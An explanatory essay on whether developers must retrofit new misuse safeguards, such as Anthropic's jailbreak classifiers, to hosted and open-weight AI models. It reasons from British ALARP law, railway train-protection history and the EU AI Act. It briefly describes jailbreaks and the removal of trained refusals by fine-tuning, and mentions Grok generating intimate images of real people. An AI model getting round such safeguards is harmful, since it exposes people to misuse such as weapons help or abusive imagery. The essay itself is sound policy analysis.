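# Retrofitting new safeguards to AI models already deployed or released with open weights

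## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Retrofitting a safeguard means adding it to something already in use. Owners of old factories and power stations have dealt with this problem for decades. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face it whenever a new protection against misuse appears, or an old one becomes cheap, after they have released a model. The developer can then upgrade the model, restrict its use, withdraw it or leave it alone. What the developer owes the people at risk depends on the law, on what engineers can still change in a released model, and on how the cost of the change compares with the harm it would prevent.

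Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has published enough figures for a worked example. *Constitutional Classifiers* (February 2025) described a filter against jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request that get round a model's training to refuse. The filter checks the messages going into the model and the answers coming out, and blocks those that could, for example, help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the filter cut the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased the computing needed by 23.7% and led the model to refuse a further 0.38% of harmless requests.

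About a year later, in January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) presented a replacement in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A test that needs very little computing screens every exchange, using numbers the model computes anyway while writing its answer. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a larger classifier, which needs more computing and reads the question and answer together. By Anthropic's own figures, the system adds roughly 1% to computing and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. That is about 500 wrongful refusals per million harmless requests, compared with about 3,800 under the old filter. The 1% is an estimate for Claude Opus 4, while the 0.05% comes from a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues call the live test a shadow deployment, which normally means that a filter judges real traffic without its verdicts reaching users.

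Suppose a developer released a model in early 2025 without an older kind of filter, because it would have increased the compute needed for every answer by nearly a quarter. A year later, people still use the model, and a better filter adds only about 1%. The company has to decide whether to add it. If the company runs the model on its own servers, the decision is about engineering and money, but if it has published the model for anyone to download, it may have no way to add the filter.

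### Models and the people who run them

Here, an AI model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as a paragraph of text. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes weights as the strengths of the connections between the simple processing units of a neural network. During training, an algorithm repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the errors and adjusts the weights to make the errors smaller.

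Pre-training is the first stage of training and uses the most computing. It trains the network on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning is further training on narrower material to adapt the model to a task or shape how it answers, and it needs much less computing. A safeguard that requires new pre-training therefore costs far more than one a developer can add by fine-tuning.

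Most people use AI models only through a system, which is one or more models together with the software around them. GPT-5 is a model, for example, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing.

A hosted model runs on servers controlled by its developer or a partner the developer has chosen. Users reach it over a network, through an app or a programming interface that lets their own software send it requests. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, but the weights stay on the servers. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. People often call these models open source, though most come without the training data and code that the term normally implies.

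Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open release "one-directional" because a developer can publish a hosted model's weights later but cannot close a model whose weights are already public. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise for AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI. It is generally friendly to openness, which gives this admission some weight. They also observe that a host can give a fix to every user at once, while a fix to an open-weight model works only where the people running it choose to install it. Even a host that sees every request, however, may know little about what its customers do with the answers.

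### Safeguards outside the model and inside it

An external safeguard is a control around the model that leaves the weights unchanged. Filters on requests and answers are the most familiar kind. A company can also log what users do, flag abnormal activity or limit which files and websites an AI agent can access. Anthropic's new filter reads the model's internal computations, but it still counts as external because adding it doesn't change the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates such controls as versatile and often effective, but imperfect, especially against attacks optimised to defeat them.

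A built-in safeguard is part of the model's weights. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, or keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered pre-training data to make open-weight models that resist tampering. Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal workings to weaken its safeguards or add harmful abilities.

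Where a safeguard sits largely determines who can add it later and who can remove it. A filter on a company's servers covers everyone who uses that service, but it doesn't cover copies of the weights running elsewhere, because it isn't part of the file people download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, which accompanied two open-weight models released in August 2025, therefore warns that some businesses will need extra safeguards to match the protections on OpenAI's service. A refusal trained into the model is included in every copy, but determined attackers can remove it by fine-tuning, and OpenAI concedes that it could not then add new protections or revoke access.

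### Withdrawal and recall

Product law distinguishes between withdrawing a product from supply and recalling what customers already hold. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines both terms for AI systems. Withdrawal is any measure that aims to prevent a system in the supply chain from becoming available on the market. Recall is any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use once deployers have it. A deployer is a person or body that uses the system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes.

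A developer can withdraw an open-weight model by taking down its download page, but it cannot recall copies already downloaded, because it cannot reach other people's machines. With a hosted model, switching off the servers can achieve both withdrawal and recall, since it ends the supply and disables use. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face can remove an open-weight model from their pages, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a real barrier to casual misusers. A motivated person can still find a copy that someone else has stored or put back online.

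The Act's definitions of withdrawal and recall both concern AI systems. Lawmakers amended other entries of *Article 3* in 2026 but left these two unchanged. The Act separately defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different downstream systems. Article 3 doesn't define withdrawal or recall for models, so the words have their ordinary meanings there. Withdrawing a model means stopping further supply, and recalling it means getting back or disabling copies already supplied.

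### The test of reasonable practicability

A developer who knows which measures are possible still needs a way to judge which are worth the money and effort. British safety law has had one since before the computer industry existed. It requires many duty-holders, the people or organisations legally responsible for a risk, to make that risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Statutes often say "so far as is reasonably practicable" instead, but the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, applies the same tests to both phrases.

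The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a miner's widow's claim that the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. The Coal Mines Act 1911 gave mine owners an absolute duty to secure the roof and sides of every travelling road, a passage that miners use to move underground. An owner who breached this duty could escape liability only by proving that avoiding the breach had not been "reasonably practicable", according to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary by the legal advice charity CASCAIDr.

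Lord Justice Asquith held that the phrase was narrower than "physically possible". The owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The defence succeeded if the owner could show that the risk was insignificant compared with the sacrifice, so that the two were grossly disproportionate. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have.

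Two features of this test set it apart from an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. The burden of proof lies on the owner, and the scales tilt towards safety from the start. Let *B* be the value of the risk that a measure would remove and *C* the sacrifice it demands. A standard cost-benefit analysis recommends the measure only if *B* is greater than *C*. Under ALARP the duty-holder must adopt it unless

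*C* > *k* × *B*,

where *k* is greater than 1. HSE calls this multiplier the proportion factor. With a factor of 3, a number chosen here only for illustration, a measure that prevented £1 million of harm would be due even at a cost of £3 million. HSE has no formula for the factor. It believes that the factor should rise with the risk, but acknowledges that no authoritative case law has considered the point.

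HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to prevent five workers from bruising their knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending that much to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people clearly is not. Most real decisions fall between these extremes, and HSE says they require judgement.

The sacrifice includes the cost of installing, operating and maintaining the measure, and any output lost as a direct result, as when a new guard makes a machine run less efficiently. The misuse filter fits this scheme fairly well, since its extra computing is an operating cost and its wrongful refusals resemble lost output. Between the two versions of the filter, both the extra computing and the wrongful refusals fell sharply, while nothing suggests that the risk also fell. If leaving the filter out was defensible in early 2025, it might therefore have become hard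 to defend a year later.

HSE says that neither the means of the individual duty-holder nor the financial viability of a project is "a legitimate factor" in assessing cost, because the regulator must offer everyone a level playing field. Otherwise an operator could run a more dangerous plant because it had less money. Applied to AI, this rule would prevent a small developer from citing lack of money as a reason to omit a filter whose cost is low relative to the risk it removes. It would also prevent anyone from requiring a rich developer to adopt a safeguard whose cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk just because the developer could afford it.

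### Relevant good practice

Inspectors seldom need to work through the computation. They usually compare what a duty-holder does with relevant good practice. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) defines this as the standards of risk control that HSE accepts as enough to meet the law, provided that a duty-holder applies them properly and to the kind of case they were meant for. The standards may come from HSE's guidance and approved codes of practice, standards bodies or trade associations. Following them is often enough to show that a risk is ALARP, but HSE may want more where a single event could harm large numbers of people.

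Good practice changes over time, and HSE names technical innovation and falling costs among the causes. Both happened with the misuse filter. One firm doing better than the rest is not enough to change good practice, and inspectors should not enforce a stricter standard that a few employers have adopted until HSE has evaluated and recognised it. A habit is also not good practice just because a whole industry shares it. On this reasoning, if Anthropic fitted its new filter to every model, its competitors would not be obliged to follow for that reason alone, nor would they be excused because none of them had done so.

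For new technologies with no relevant good practice of their own, HSE expects duty-holders to follow existing good practice as far as it applies, ask what more they could do, and compare the risk with the sacrifice from first principles. HSE still presumes that they will take the further measure. ALARP is useful for the present question partly because it also covers things already built, and HSE accepts that the same test may require less of them than of a new plant.

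### How far the test applies to AI

The test already has legal force over some uses of AI. HSE requires a risk assessment where a use of AI affects health and safety at work, with controls that reduce the risk so far as is reasonably practicable, and it plans to publish new guidance in 2026/27. Its statement on AI contains nothing about general-purpose models as such, and we found no case of HSE or any other regulator applying ALARP to one. For a developer deciding what to do about a released model, ALARP is therefore an analogy. It is a well-tried way of judging, but binding duties have to come from elsewhere, such as the AI Act.

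Researchers have begun to apply ALARP to AI. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) uses the principle to assess complex models, including deep neural networks, for safety-critical engineering work. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recommends it for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy, partly because the severity of a risk can seem infinite if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe. ALARP may not solve that problem, because no finite cost could be grossly disproportionate to an infinite loss, and the developer would have to adopt every proposed measure. The test may still be workable because HSE requires duty-holders to consider only hazards that are a reasonably foreseeable cause of harm.

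Another of HSE's limits weakens the analogy more. HSE includes in the computation only the risks that the duty-holder can control, or whose consequences it can mitigate, in the conduct of its undertaking. A mine owner can go back underground and prop up the roof, but a developer that has published a model's weights has given up most of its control over the risks. Under a test based only on what the developer can still do, it may have to do very little, however large the remaining risk.

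## What ALARP requires of existing installations

In *Ageing and degradation management*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates Great Britain's nuclear sites, distinguishes physical ageing from obsolescence. An installation becomes obsolete when it goes out of date as knowledge, technology and standards advance, even if it hasn't worn out. The weights of an AI model don't physically degrade, so obsolescence is the only kind of ageing that affects them.

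British safety law requires the owner of an obsolete plant to keep reducing its risks, but not to rebuild it to the latest standard whatever the cost. Regulators have worked out the details for chemical works, nuclear sites and railways, and their conclusions apply to released AI models only by analogy.

### HSE's steps for an existing plant

HSE expects a duty-holder reviewing an existing plant to start by comparing its safety measures with current good practice, rather than the practice of the year the plant was built. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for its inspectors reissued in October 2025 (issue 12.3), takes the same approach to older nuclear facilities. When a code or standard becomes stricter, HSE wants the duty-holder to check whether the plant can meet the new version.

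The duty-holder then compares each possible improvement with the plant as it stands today. The benefit is the risk the measure would remove, and the sacrifice is the cost of adding it now. For a new plant, nobody can separate the cost of the safety measures from the cost of construction, so HSE starts from a design already known to be reasonably practicable and asks what more the builder could do.

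The duty-holder must adopt every improvement whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The cost includes output lost while the plant is shut down for the work, but HSE expects owners to keep that loss small, for example by waiting for planned maintenance. It may be reasonable to fit a measure during a shutdown that would happen anyway, even if it would be unreasonable to stop the plant just to fit it. HSE also asks owners to consider each location separately. A measure that costs too much across a whole system may still be required where the risk is highest or the work is cheapest.

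If an installation cannot meet the full modern standard, the duty-holder has to look for partial or alternative measures. ONR also expects operators to consider implementing part of an option, and it accepts that a quick, simple measure can bring an early benefit while the operator prepares a fuller one.

Partial measures create a difficulty because each one leaves less risk for the next to remove. Suppose the present risk is worth £10 million. A full measure would cost £20 million and remove £9 million of the risk, while a partial measure would cost £2 million and remove £6 million. With a proportion factor of 3, the full measure is required, because £20 million is less than three times £9 million. But if the owner fits the partial measure first, the full one can remove only another £3 million. Its cost is then well over three times its benefit, so it is no longer required.

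*Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014), from the offshore industry's trade body, Oil & Gas UK, describes this effect. To limit abuse, HSE compares every option with the same baseline, the present situation. The owner should then choose the option, or combination of options, that leaves the least risk without a grossly disproportionate cost. HSE will not accept a less protective option just because it is significantly cheaper. In the invented example, the owner would have to fit the full measure but could use the partial one in the meantime.

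### Why an old plant may carry more risk than a new one

Two similar plants can both meet the ALARP duty even though the older one is more dangerous. HSE lists four factors that could lead to this difference but doesn't claim the list is complete.

One consideration is whether the measure can be fitted at all. Dyer's *The future for UK train protection systems* reports that engineers who wanted to add automatic braking to British trains in the 1990s had to find space for the equipment in existing rolling stock. They got round this by building on a warning system the trains already had. An AI developer can put a filter on its own servers but not on computers where other people run the model.

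Fitting a measure late also adds to its cost. *The economics of railway safety* (Evans, 2013) explains that the full version of automatic braking was especially expensive to add to existing signalling because it needed a great deal of new equipment on both the tracks and the trains. An AI developer that wanted to remove dangerous material from a finished model's training data would face a similar extra cost, because it would have to repeat the training.

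Installing a safeguard may also be dangerous. Oil & Gas UK gives the example of a valve on an undersea oil pipeline that protects the crew of the platform above. If the owner adds it after the platform is in use, divers have to risk their lives to install it. HSE requires the owner to weigh the risk of installing a measure against its benefit. If the measure creates a different hazard, the owner must also reduce that new risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and should abandon the measure if the new risk would still be greater than the old one.

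The last factor is the plant's remaining life. A safeguard that could protect people for 30 years provides only a tenth of that benefit in a plant that will close in three, but may cost just as much to fit.

All four factors count in the assessment, but none exempts an owner. Neither the installation's age nor a lack of money excuses an owner who could fit a cheap and effective measure now.

### When a short remaining life counts

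Remaining life is the easiest of these factors to abuse, because the owner usually decides when to close the plant. Let *b* be the value of the risk that a measure removes each year, and *T* the number of years left. Ignoring any discounting of future benefits, the owner may refuse the measure only if

*C* > *k* × *b* × *T*,

where *C* is the cost and *k* the proportion factor, as before. Suppose a measure costs £6 million, removes risk worth £200,000 a year, and the factor is 3. The measure is due if the plant will run for ten years or more. An owner who expects to close in five years can lawfully refuse it on these numbers. If the owner then extends the plant's life by five years, and later by another five, the plant will have run for 15 years without a safeguard that was worth fitting at the start.

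ONR therefore attaches conditions to the argument. The plant's remaining life must be short relative to its design life. The end of that life must be "irrevocably fixed", typically no more than ten years away. The operator must keep monitoring the plant and reviewing its safety, including through the periodic reviews its site licence requires. It must also update its ALARP case with current data and standards. The risk must always stay below the level ONR treats as unacceptable. Even if an operator meets all these conditions, ONR says only that it "may accept" the argument.

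ONR also doesn't generally accept that extra risk during a plant's working life is justified solely because it will be brief, for example when an operator disconnects a safety system for maintenance.

These conditions don't bind AI developers, but they would be a sensible test of a developer's claim that a model is too near retirement to be worth upgrading. A company can announce a retirement date for a hosted model and keep to it, but the date isn't irrevocably fixed if the company has postponed such dates before or could easily postpone this one. The developer of an open-weight model could never meet this condition, because it cannot stop other people from running their copies. It might still have other good reasons not to retrofit the model.

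### When the risk is intolerable

British regulators apply ALARP alongside a separate judgement about how much risk society will tolerate. They class risks as unacceptable, tolerable or broadly acceptable. Oil & Gas UK's guidance repeats HSE's suggested upper limits on an individual's risk of death, which are 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public, who benefit less directly from the activity. ONR has its own nine numerical targets, each with a Basic Safety Level above which the risk is unacceptable.

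ONR notes that a risk may be unacceptable even though the operator has done everything reasonably practicable, and that a very low risk may still breach the duty if the operator has overlooked a reasonable improvement. An old plant is particularly likely to be in the first position, because the improvements that would make it safe may cost far too much.

If ONR judges a risk intolerable, an operator cannot use that cost to justify carrying on. ONR expects the operator to stop operating the facility unless there is no safer alternative, and it rules out using cost-benefit analysis to justify the risk. HSE told inspectors in its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covered major chemical sites and has since been withdrawn, that operators must reduce intolerable risks "almost irrespective of cost". So an operator of an old plant can rely on remaining life, late fitting costs and the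 other factors only when the risk is within the tolerable band.

The exception for cases with no safer alternative matters because closing a plant doesn't always remove the hazard. McFadden (2020), in *Regulation of UK Nuclear Legacy Facilities*, describes early nuclear industry buildings, some over 60 years old, that still hold radioactive waste. Many are in the intolerable band or close to it. Stopping work doesn't make them safe, because the buildings decay and the risk of a release grows. Removing the waste disturbs it and raises the risk for a time. McFadden, who worked at ONR, argues that the regulator should accept a controlled short-term increase in risk to remove the hazard sooner, provided the increase isn't itself intolerable. Refusing any increase had led to inaction in the past while the buildings deteriorated.

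Withdrawing an open-weight model leaves a hazard behind, as closing a nuclear waste store does. But the nuclear operator still has the waste and can work on it, while the developer cannot change copies that others have downloaded. Switching off a hosted model is more like closing an ordinary plant.

### Reverse ALARP

Reverse ALARP is the argument that owners may give up a safeguard they already have because it would not be worth buying today. Oil & Gas UK describes a version in which a safeguard has stopped working and the owner claims that the cost of restoring it is grossly disproportionate to the benefit because the plant is due to close soon.

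This appears to follow from HSE's own steps. The weighing starts from the present situation, which doesn't include a safeguard that has broken. Repairing it then looks like a new purchase, which the owner may refuse if too few years remain. An owner could therefore benefit from letting safety equipment fail.

Oil & Gas UK rejects the argument. It reasons that the owner must still meet good practice, and that if someone installed the safeguard, good practice must include repairing it. The owner can leave it out only if the original reason for it has gone, for example because the hazard no longer exists. A short remaining life may therefore excuse an owner from adding a new safeguard, but not from repairing an old one.

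Oil & Gas UK is an industry body, and its guidance isn't binding. HSE's current position is a little looser. It permits duty-holders to relax controls when circumstances change, provided that the risks remain as low as reasonably practicable. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, an HSE circular for inspectors of major hazards, was stricter and described such relaxation as exceptional. Its examples were new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than previously thought, and a large fall in the number of people at risk. HSE has withdrawn that circular, but it still does not normally accept less protection than current good practice provides, so a reverse ALARP argument fails wherever the safeguard remains good practice.

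The harder case is a safeguard that good practice never required. Oil & Gas UK assumes that any safeguard an owner installed must have been good practice, but some owners do more than the law requires. If they could never remove the extra safeguards, they might hesitate to try new ones. Two identical plants would also face different duties because one owner had been more cautious. A better rule would let owners remove a voluntary safeguard after showing that the remaining risk is still ALARP, but would not let them treat a broken safeguard as if it had never been installed.

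Applied to AI, this rule would prevent a developer from switching off an established misuse filter just because the model had only a few months of service left. The developer could still replace an expensive filter with a cheaper one that gave at least the same protection, because HSE accepts different ways of controlling a risk if the result is no more dangerous than good practice.

### Train protection on British railways

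Britain's railways show how these ideas worked in a large, expensive retrofit. By the 1980s most trains had the Automatic Warning System, which sounded a warning in the cab as the train approached a red signal and applied the brakes if the driver failed to respond. But a driver could cancel the warning and continue past the signal. Automatic Train Protection (ATP) was much more thorough because it monitored the train's speed continuously and braked whenever the train was going too fast for the track or the signals.

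British Rail, the national operator, planned to install ATP across the whole network and set up two pilot projects. Evans recounts that by 1994 these had shown that the system worked but was poor value for money. The rail safety regulator told the transport minister that, by HSE's usual criteria, fitting ATP everywhere was not reasonably practicable, and that other safety spending would probably save more lives for the money. In March 1995 the minister decided against network-wide installation, and the railways were to develop a less comprehensive system instead.

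The result was the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS). It uses pairs of radio loops on the track at selected signals. One pair triggers the brakes if a train approaches a red signal too fast, and another triggers them if a train passes the signal at red. The system does not check a train's speed between signals.

The minister had therefore rejected ATP before the two crashes that later dominated the debate. A high-speed train passed a red signal at Southall in September 1997, and seven people died. Another train did the same at Ladbroke Grove in October 1999, and 31 people died. On 10 August 1999, eight weeks before Ladbroke Grove, the government laid the regulations that made TPWS compulsory, according to Hansard (2000), the official record of Parliament. The regulations set a deadline of 2004. After Ladbroke Grove, Railtrack, the company then responsible for the tracks, promised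 to finish by 2003.

Evans estimated the costs and safety benefits of both systems over 20 years. He doesn't give a cost per death prevented, but his figures are enough for a rough estimate of it. Dividing the value of the casualties prevented by the value he places on one death (£784,000 for ATP and £1.25 million for TPWS) gives about 32 deaths prevented for ATP and 47 for TPWS, counting injuries as fractions of a death.

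| | ATP | TPWS |
|---|---|---|
| Base year | 1994 | 2002 |
| Discount rate | 8% a year | None |
| Cost | £482 million | £550 million |
| Value of casualties prevented | £25 million | £59 million |
| Value of damage and disruption prevented | £32 million | £40 million |
| Benefit divided by cost | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Cost per death prevented (calculated from the rows above) | About £15 million | About £12 million |

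The two costs per death are not directly comparable. The ATP calculation discounts future deaths, which reduces their number and makes each one look more expensive to prevent, but it also uses older prices, which make each one look cheaper. Evans also thinks that the 1994 estimate of ATP's cost was too low. Even so, it is striking that the cheap substitute ended up with a higher cost than the original estimate for the full system. Dyer reports that TPWS had become substantially more complex and expensive than planned by the time trials began in 1998.

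On these figures, ATP would have cost about 8.5 times its benefit and TPWS about 5.6 times. Whether those costs were grossly disproportionate depends on the disproportion factor used. ONR cites suggestions by John Locke, a former head of HSE, at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station that the factor should be about 2 for low risks to the public and around 10 for higher ones. Neither system would have been required at a factor of 2, but both would have been at 10. The ratios also depend on the value placed on a life. HSE's own assessment of TPWS used £2.65 million per death (Hansard, 2002), which would bring the TPWS ratio down to about 3. By 2002 HSE had stopped encouraging the use of such higher values.

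Evans doubts that a disproportion factor is needed. When the Court of Appeal decided the *Edwards* case in 1949, the only available money value for the miner's life was his widow's compensation of £984, or about £27,000 in 2009 prices. The official value of preventing a death in 2009 was £1.59 million, about 60 times as much. Evans argues that this higher value already gives safety the extra weight that the court wanted gross disproportion to give it. The rail regulator replied that Parliament would have worded the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 differently if it had wanted a different test. The regulator's legal argument is stronger, but Evans's point is a good reason to avoid unknowingly combining a generous value of life with a large factor.

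Riddington, Beck and Cowie, in *Evaluating train protection systems*, criticised the usual method of applying a single expected value to accidents that are rare but catastrophic. They drew on their work for the official inquiry into both crashes.

The regulations made TPWS compulsory, so nobody had to settle whether it was reasonably practicable. Dyer explains that under the ordinary duty HSE could enforce only what was reasonably practicable, so regulation and public money were the only sure way to get the new systems fitted. After two fatal accidents, the US Congress went further in 2008 and required a full system known as Positive Train Control, although the government estimated that its safety benefits were worth only about 5% of the cost. ALARP thus sets a minimum for retrofits, and a legislature can demand more if it finds certain accidents intolerable.

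The inquiry, led by Professor John Uff and Lord Cullen, found that TPWS would have prevented the crash at Ladbroke Grove but not the one at Southall. The high-speed train at Southall was already fitted with ATP as part of a pilot, and the system would have prevented the crash if it had been switched on. A decision not to retrofit can be defensible even if a disaster follows. Lord Cullen's separate report on Ladbroke Grove accepted that Thames Trains, which ran the train that passed the signal, had made a "reasonable" decision in 1998 not to fit ATP, according to the trade journal Railway Gazette.

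Uff and Cullen expected TPWS to cut the likelihood of deaths from trains passing red signals by about two-thirds, but they had reservations. The basic system could handle speeds only up to about 75 mph, and about a third of the network allowed higher speeds. A fault could also disable it without warning the driver. Some witnesses wanted to abandon TPWS and bring forward a full European system. The inquiry replied that cancelling TPWS would not bring the better system any sooner.

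Engineers installed TPWS across the network in 2002 and 2003, ahead of the legal deadline. Evans found no fatal accident between then and early 2012 that ATP would have prevented. Before TPWS, trains passing red signals had caused fewer than one fatal accident every two years, so about eight years without one is encouraging but not conclusive. Railway Gazette later reported that TPWS had cut the risk from passed signals, excessive speed and collisions with buffers by 60%. It did so while covering only about 40% of the network, mostly at dangerous places such as junctions. HSE recommends this kind of selective fitting where a measure costs too much to apply everywhere.

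The success of TPWS also weakened the case for installing a better system. Passenger groups had warned the inquiry that companies would be slower to install the European system once they had paid for TPWS, and Evans concluded that the remaining safety benefits of full ATP were even smaller than in the 1990s. When Railway Gazette reported the 60% reduction, Britain still had full protection on only limited sections of the main line. Adding a cheap filter to an old AI model would similarly weaken the developer's case for costly retraining, since there would be less risk left for retraining to remove.

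## What the law requires of AI models already on the market

ALARP doesn't bind the developers of general-purpose AI models, so any legal duty to improve a released model must come from other rules. As of the end of 2026, most of these rules are European. The EU's AI Act sets a deadline for older models to meet duties written for new ones, and amendments adopted in July 2026 require some systems already in service to add specific safeguards. A new liability law can also make developers pay for harm that results from a missing update, but only for products released from December 2026 onward. None of these rules imposes a general duty to retrofit like the one under ALARP.

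### The 2027 deadline for older models

The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply a year later. A provider is broadly the company that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training, and most must also keep technical documentation. If the Act classes a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, the provider must also assess and mitigate that risk.

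Article 111(3) gives providers of general-purpose models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 two extra years, until 2 August 2027, to "take the necessary steps" to comply. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, reproduces the text in *Article 111*, part of its online edition of the Act. The 2026 amendments changed other parts of the article but not this deadline. By contrast, the Act exempts most older high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, unless their design changes significantly.

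A provider can write missing documents in 2027, but repeating the training of a model it finished in 2023 would be expensive. In July 2025 the European Commission, which supervises these models, published guidelines on how it interprets the duties. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will use them to guide enforcement. In a passage that the news site PPC Land quotes, the Commission acknowledges that "providers may face various challenges" in meeting the 2027 deadline.

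*Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, reports that the Commission conceded that providers don't have to retrain a model already on the market, or make it unlearn anything, if that isn't feasible. Unlearning means altering a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. Where information is missing, the provider must disclose the gap and justify it. For example, a company with incomplete records of the web pages it collected in 2022 could publish a partial summary of its training data and explain what is missing. The law firm Paul, Weiss confirms that existing providers have until the 2027 deadline to publish this summary.

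This kind of disclosure helps copyright owners and regulators, but it doesn't make the model safer. The concession covers only retraining and unlearning, which change the weights. A provider can add a filter to a hosted model without doing either, so if an older model needed a filter to mitigate a systemic risk, its provider could not use the concession to justify leaving it out after August 2027.

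### The Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to demand changes to a particular model. Under *Article 93*, it may request "where necessary and appropriate" that a provider comply with its basic duties, mitigate a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can request mitigation only if its evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. The article sets no such condition for restriction, withdrawal or recall, even though those measures are more drastic. General EU law still requires them to be proportionate, so the Commission would probably need at least as much evidence to request a model's withdrawal as to request a new filter.

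The AI Office, the part of the Commission that handles these cases, can hold a structured dialogue with the provider before the Commission requests anything. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to mitigate it, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. This would be a sensible way to settle a dispute over a retrofit, since the provider usually knows best which safeguards its model can support.

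Although Article 93 refers only to requests, a provider that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (PPC Land). In a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, lawmakers also gave providers procedural rights as a safeguard (Springlex, 2024).

The Commission might be able to use Article 93 on older models before their 2027 deadline. Article 111(3) postpones providers' obligations but doesn't mention the Commission's powers, and the Commission can ask a provider to mitigate a risk or withdraw a model even if the provider hasn't breached the Act. A provider would probably object that lawmakers had given it until then to comply. The Commission doesn't appear to have used Article 93 as of early October 2026, so neither argument has been tested.

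The article has no special rule for a provider that is unable to do what the Commission asks, such as recall an open-weight model.

### New safeguards for systems already in service

The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, come closer to an ordinary duty to retrofit. From 2 December 2026, they ban certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or that generate or alter realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Negotiators agreed on the ban in May, after worldwide outrage over nude images of real people made with the chatbot Grok, according to the Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026).

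Under the wording in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider may not place a system on the market if it is intended to make such images. The ban also applies if the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards". These safeguards must reliably prevent the images and correct any misuse that people observe or report. This is narrower than a ban on every system capable of making such images, which would cover most image generators. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make such material.

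The recitals of the Omnibus, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), list possible measures, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and detecting abuse. Under the recitals, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. This is a little more lenient than the article's requirement to "reliably prevent" them. Because the standard depends on current technology, an older filter may stop being adequate once a better one becomes standard.

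It is less certain whether a provider must keep up with this standard after release. The article prohibits placing a system on the market or putting it into service, phrases the Act uses for first supply or first use. A company that released an image generator in 2025 could argue that it did so lawfully, before the ban applied.

This argument looks weak because the exemption for older high-risk systems expressly leaves the Act's prohibitions unaffected, and a provider can correct reported misuse only after release. Lawmakers also suggested that providers who keep effective control of a system, for example through a website, could follow up on cases of misuse.

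European Union lawmakers expected less of providers with less control over their systems. If people get around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures only if these are reasonable for the system, and the lawmakers named open-source release as a relevant circumstance in judging that. A company that hosts its system might have to block a new workaround for all its users, while one that published its system openly might only have to fix the copy it still offers.

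Article 50(2) also requires a retrofit by a fixed date. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable form. Systems released since 2 August 2026 have had to comply from the start, but those already on the market have until 2 December 2026. Lawmakers allowed the four months so that providers could adapt without disrupting the market. The law firm Cobalt says that nobody has to mark content already in circulation before 2 August, though the Commission recommends it where technically feasible.

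The marking rule applies to an older system even if it will soon be retired. Such a strict rule is easier to justify because a provider can often mark the output as the system generates it, without retraining the model.

Both rules apply to AI systems, so a developer that publishes only a model's weights may have no duty under them until someone builds a system around the model. When the same company provides both the model and the system, as with most leading chatbots, the Omnibus generally puts the AI Office in charge of enforcement. The office can order a system's withdrawal or recall and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that doesn't comply.

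### Liability for missing updates

Regulators enforce the AI Act, but injured people can claim compensation in court under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). The directive treats software as a product, whether people install it or use it over a network, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but they don't have to prove negligence.

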